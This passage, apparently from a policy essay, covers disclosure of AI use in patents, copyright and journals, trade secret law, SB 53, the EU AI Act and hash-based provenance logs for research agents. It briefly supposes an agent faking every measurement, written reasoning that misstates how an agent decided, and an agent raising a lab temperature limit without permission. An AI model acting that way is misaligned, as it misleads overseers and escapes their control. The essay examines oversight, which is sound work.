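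A duty to report AI use would have precedents in patent law. American patents on federally funded inventions must already state that the government paid for the work, and a treaty that WIPO's members adopted in 2024 would make applicants disclose the origin of genetic resources they relied on. Neither fact decides whether an invention is new or obvious. The main difficulty is that an applicant risks very little by disclosing federal funding but may lose the patent by disclosing that an agent had the idea.

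### Copyright registration and scientific papers

Since March 2023, the U.S. Copyright Office has required applicants for copyright registration to disclose when a work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, exclude that material from the claim, and briefly explain what the human author did. An applicant who conceals AI-generated material can lose the registration, and the owner of an American work needs a registration before suing for infringement.

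People have a better reason to be honest about AI use in a copyright registration than in a patent application. A scientist who admits that an agent wrote half her report keeps the copyright in the other half, but a company that admits an agent conceived its molecule may be unable to patent it. Thousands of registrations already cover works with AI material, which shows that an office can routinely ask applicants about AI use. But these registrations reveal little about research, because registration is voluntary and companies have no reason to register code they keep on their own servers. The form also covers who wrote the text, not whether the findings are true, so a registration could be accurate even if an agent had faked every measurement in the report.

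Scientific journals also ask authors to disclose AI use, but few do. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reports that every major publisher introduced disclosure rules within months of ChatGPT's release, yet only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose the use of a language model. That share includes manuscripts whose authors used no AI, so it doesn't measure how many authors broke the rules. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many authors use AI without disclosing it.

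Authors also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Readers who learned that AI had helped with a manuscript rated it 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. Castellacci and colleagues conclude that voluntary rules can't work while disclosure hurts the author and benefits everyone else. They want disclosure to be mandatory, standardised and verifiable. Verification is the hardest of these, because reviewers for a machine-learning workshop have already given a fully AI-generated paper scores high enough for acceptance.

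### Does disclosure change what other people do?

Two historical studies suggest that it does. Until 2000 the United States kept patent applications confidential until it granted them. A 1999 law introduced publication at 18 months, which brought most disclosures forward by about two years. In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, the economists Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu compared the affected American patents with European patents on the same inventions, whose publication dates the law did not change.

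After the change, later patents cited the American patents more often and sooner. Applicants abandoned fewer applications, and very similar patents overlapped less, which suggests that companies were duplicating less research. Listed companies that had been more exposed to long waits for patent grants also increased their research spending, by about 4% for each standard deviation of exposure. Citations are an imperfect sign of learning, since lawyers and examiners add many of them, but the comparison with European patents on the same inventions rules out many other explanations.

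Daniel Gross studied compulsory secrecy in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. During the Second World War, the US patent office placed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications, many of them in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The orders stopped examination and forbade inventors to disclose their work or file abroad. Nearly all of them ended with the war. Affected companies moved their patenting away from those fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also held back commercial use and later inventions by others, but it did seem to keep the technology out of public view, as intended.

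Wartime companies had reasons to change direction that companies today don't have, so the effects Gross found may differ in size today. Both studies also measured only the disclosure of inventions, so they don't show the value of disclosing failed experiments or an agent's logs. That value may be large. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents which can read only public data will propose experiments that a private laboratory has already tried and rejected. Agents built on similar models are especially likely to pursue the same dead ends.

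### Ways past secrecy

A court can make a company produce records that it would never publish. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting to Define What AI Discovery Means* (2025) lists prompts, outputs, AI-written summaries, and limited records of who used which tool and when as material an opponent might request. It contrasts these with system-wide logs and training data. That distinction could matter a great deal for an autonomous research agent, because most of its activity happens without anyone typing a prompt.

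The limits are still changing. The court that ordered OpenAI to keep all its output logs later ended that broad requirement. In May 2026 a federal court in Connecticut ruled that an expert witness had to hand over her side's AI prompts as part of her method, but the order was on hold sixteen days later, according to ACEDS's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026).

The public learns little even when a request for trade secrets in a lawsuit succeeds, because judges routinely restrict the secrets to the parties' lawyers and experts, and most lawsuits settle before trial. Someone also has to sue first, and a neighbour worried about the company's laboratory may lack the money and motive that a patent owner's rival has.

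Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, is immune from liability under federal and state trade secret law, even if no lawsuit has been filed. The immunity also covers disclosures in court documents filed under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees, or they can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee they later sue.

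A technician who suspected an illegal reaction could safely send the agent's logs to a workplace safety inspector, but not to a journalist. She might also have no protection if the agent had broken only the laboratory's own rules, or had done something alarming but legal.

### What AI laws make companies report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers some lawful but dangerous behaviour. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Those assessments could cover a developer's research agents, if the agents might contribute to a disaster such as the release of a biological weapon.

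California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to public safety, even when nobody has broken another law.

SB 53 lets companies keep a good deal confidential. They may remove trade secrets from what they publish if they describe the kind of information removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. California's public records law doesn't cover the incident reports. From 2027 the public will get an annual summary that combines incidents and doesn't identify the companies. The drug company in the molecule story has no duties under SB 53 unless it trains a frontier model itself.

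The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A drug company could rely on this exemption for an agent it built only for its own laboratory, but the developer of a general-purpose model that also writes code and answers customers could not. Developers of general-purpose models must give regulators technical documentation on request, and developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. Officials who receive this information must protect trade secrets, including source code.

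The Act also requires automatic logs for systems it classes as high-risk, and deployers will have to keep them for at least six months. ComplexDiscovery, a news site on electronic evidence, reports that the July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Wang points out that the Act doesn't treat inventing as a high-risk use, so the delay matters little for research agents. A company could therefore run an agent in Europe without a duty under the Act to log its work, although chemical safety and other laws would still apply.

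Wang argues that legislators should design patent law and AI regulation together. American inventors face a demanding inventorship test but no AI-law compliance costs for using AI to invent, while European inventors face an easier test but more regulation of the tools. The burdens are reasonably balanced, but neither system gives anyone much information. American inventors have to prepare evidence for a challenge that may never come, and the European rules mostly concern the developer's model. Under neither system does an inspector regularly see what a drug company's agent is doing.

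### Inventorship records as an audit trail

Companies that want American patents have a reason to save prompts, outputs, rejected options and dated notes of who decided what, so they may already be creating the records a regulator would need after an accident. Asking to see those records would add little cost, since the company would already have paid to keep them, and the notes would have been written during the work.

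Inventorship records are kept to establish credit, so they leave out most of what an inspector would look for. If a solvent caught fire in an automated laboratory, the inventorship file might show that a chemist chose the scaffold and rejected two alternatives. It probably wouldn't record who raised the temperature limit, whether the agent had asked for permission, or whether an alarm had gone off earlier that week.

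A company's file on human inventorship exists only for projects that might lead to a patent, because the company has no patent reason to document a search that failed or one whose result it plans to keep secret. A company with a weak claim to human inventorship may prefer to record little, and nobody outside the company sees the file until there is a dispute. Lawyers who expect a judge to read the notes will also encourage staff to write them for a judge.

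A company could partly solve this by keeping one complete, automatic log for both its patent lawyers and its safety staff to use. The lawyers may object, because a rival who saw it would learn how little the chemist did.

### Provenance logs

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose making such logs part of the infrastructure for automated science. Their system relies on hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. A laboratory can publish the hash and keep the file private. If it later shows the file to an inspector, she can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has edited the file since the hash was published.

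For the drug company, the proposal would work roughly like this:

1. Before any experiment, the system hashes the agent's instructions, the material it was working from and its experimental plan, and adds the hash to a ledger that nobody can alter.
2. Laboratory instruments sign their own measurements with a secure chip and attach the time and the machine settings.
3. The system records each time an agent uses an earlier hypothesis or dataset, building a map of which results depend on which.
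4. If the molecule earns money, software follows the map and pays the people and companies whose work contributed.

These records mainly serve to divide credit and money, but they would also help an investigator establish who did what. Tomašev and colleagues want it always to be clear which person or AI system took each action, and why. They also suggest storing the agents' full reasoning temporarily so that auditors can look for fraud or incompetence. King argues that developers of AI scientists need to provide complete provenance, partly because these systems' reasoning can lead directly to dangerous physical actions.

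A hash proves that a record hasn't changed, but not that it was true or complete. If a company runs a second agent without connecting it to the ledger, the ledger will still look perfect. Signed measurements make fabrication harder, but someone can still put the wrong sample in the machine. An agent's written reasoning may also be a poor account of how it reached its decision.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that the logs may also be unreadable to human experts, and that reviewers may trust automated summaries of them too readily. They would generate readable reports from the logs at important points. An inspector would then depend on another AI system for an account of what the first one did, so she would want to choose that system herself.

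A proposed registry of failed experiments would address one of the largest gaps in what patents disclose. Laboratories would publish hashes of the settings for every experiment they run. An agent planning a new experiment could check whether somebody had already tried it and, if so, pay for the details.

Sharing hashes of its failed experiments would let a drug company sell information about a failure without giving it away first, but the method is weak when the experiments are easy to guess. A rival could hash millions of plausible molecules on an ordinary computer and look for matches, which would reveal what the company had tested. Adding a secret random number to each hash would prevent this, but two laboratories that ran the same experiment would then no longer produce matching hashes. The company would probably need a trusted body to make the comparison in private.

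### When publishing is dangerous

Some discoveries should probably not be public. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had taken a drug-design model that normally avoided toxic molecules and reversed it to seek them. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as potentially lethal, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of the molecules.

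Sharing failures has the same problem. A list of the molecules that the drug company rejected would save other laboratories time, but some of them failed because they were poisonous, so the list would also point readers to poisons. Patents pose a risk too, because the enablement requirement makes the applicant explain how to make the invention, and a reader with bad intentions can follow that explanation as well as anyone else.

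Tomašev and colleagues note that scientists have limited publication before. Geneticists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA at the Asilomar conference in 1975, and in 2011 a dispute broke out over whether to publish experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Agents make such decisions harder because they could produce dangerous findings faster than committees can review them. Tomašev and colleagues propose structured access, in which approved researchers use sensitive systems through monitored online services. The operator would check identities, audit the work and cut off anyone who misused the service.

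Proponents of restricting access acknowledge the objection that it concentrates power and may slow the discovery of countermeasures. Google would also be a natural provider of such services. The case for restrictions is strongest for biological weapons, where a single published method could do great harm before anyone had a defence. It is much weaker for a battery material or a failed cancer drug. Regulators can see information that the public cannot, as already happens with California's incident reports, so the danger of publishing a finding is not a reason to hide it from them.

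The United States can still issue the kind of secrecy orders that Gross studied. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can review sensitive patent applications, and the USPTO can block publication and the grant of a patent if disclosure would harm national security. Each order lasts up to a year, but the agencies can renew it. In recent years, more than 5,000 orders have been in force at a time.

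Companies must get a licence from the USPTO before they file abroad for an invention made in the United States, unless they filed an American application at least six months earlier and no secrecy order applies. Under the USPTO's 2024 guidance, practitioners must also take care not to export controlled technical data when they use AI tools, because some of these tools may run on servers in other countries.

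Secrecy orders would miss much of what research agents find. They cover threats to national security, which may not include every threat to public health. They also require a patent application, so defence agencies never review a discovery that the company keeps as a trade secret or posts directly online. An agent that found a dangerous molecule while looking for a drug would most likely record it only in its logs, as a failed candidate, where no patent examiner would see it.
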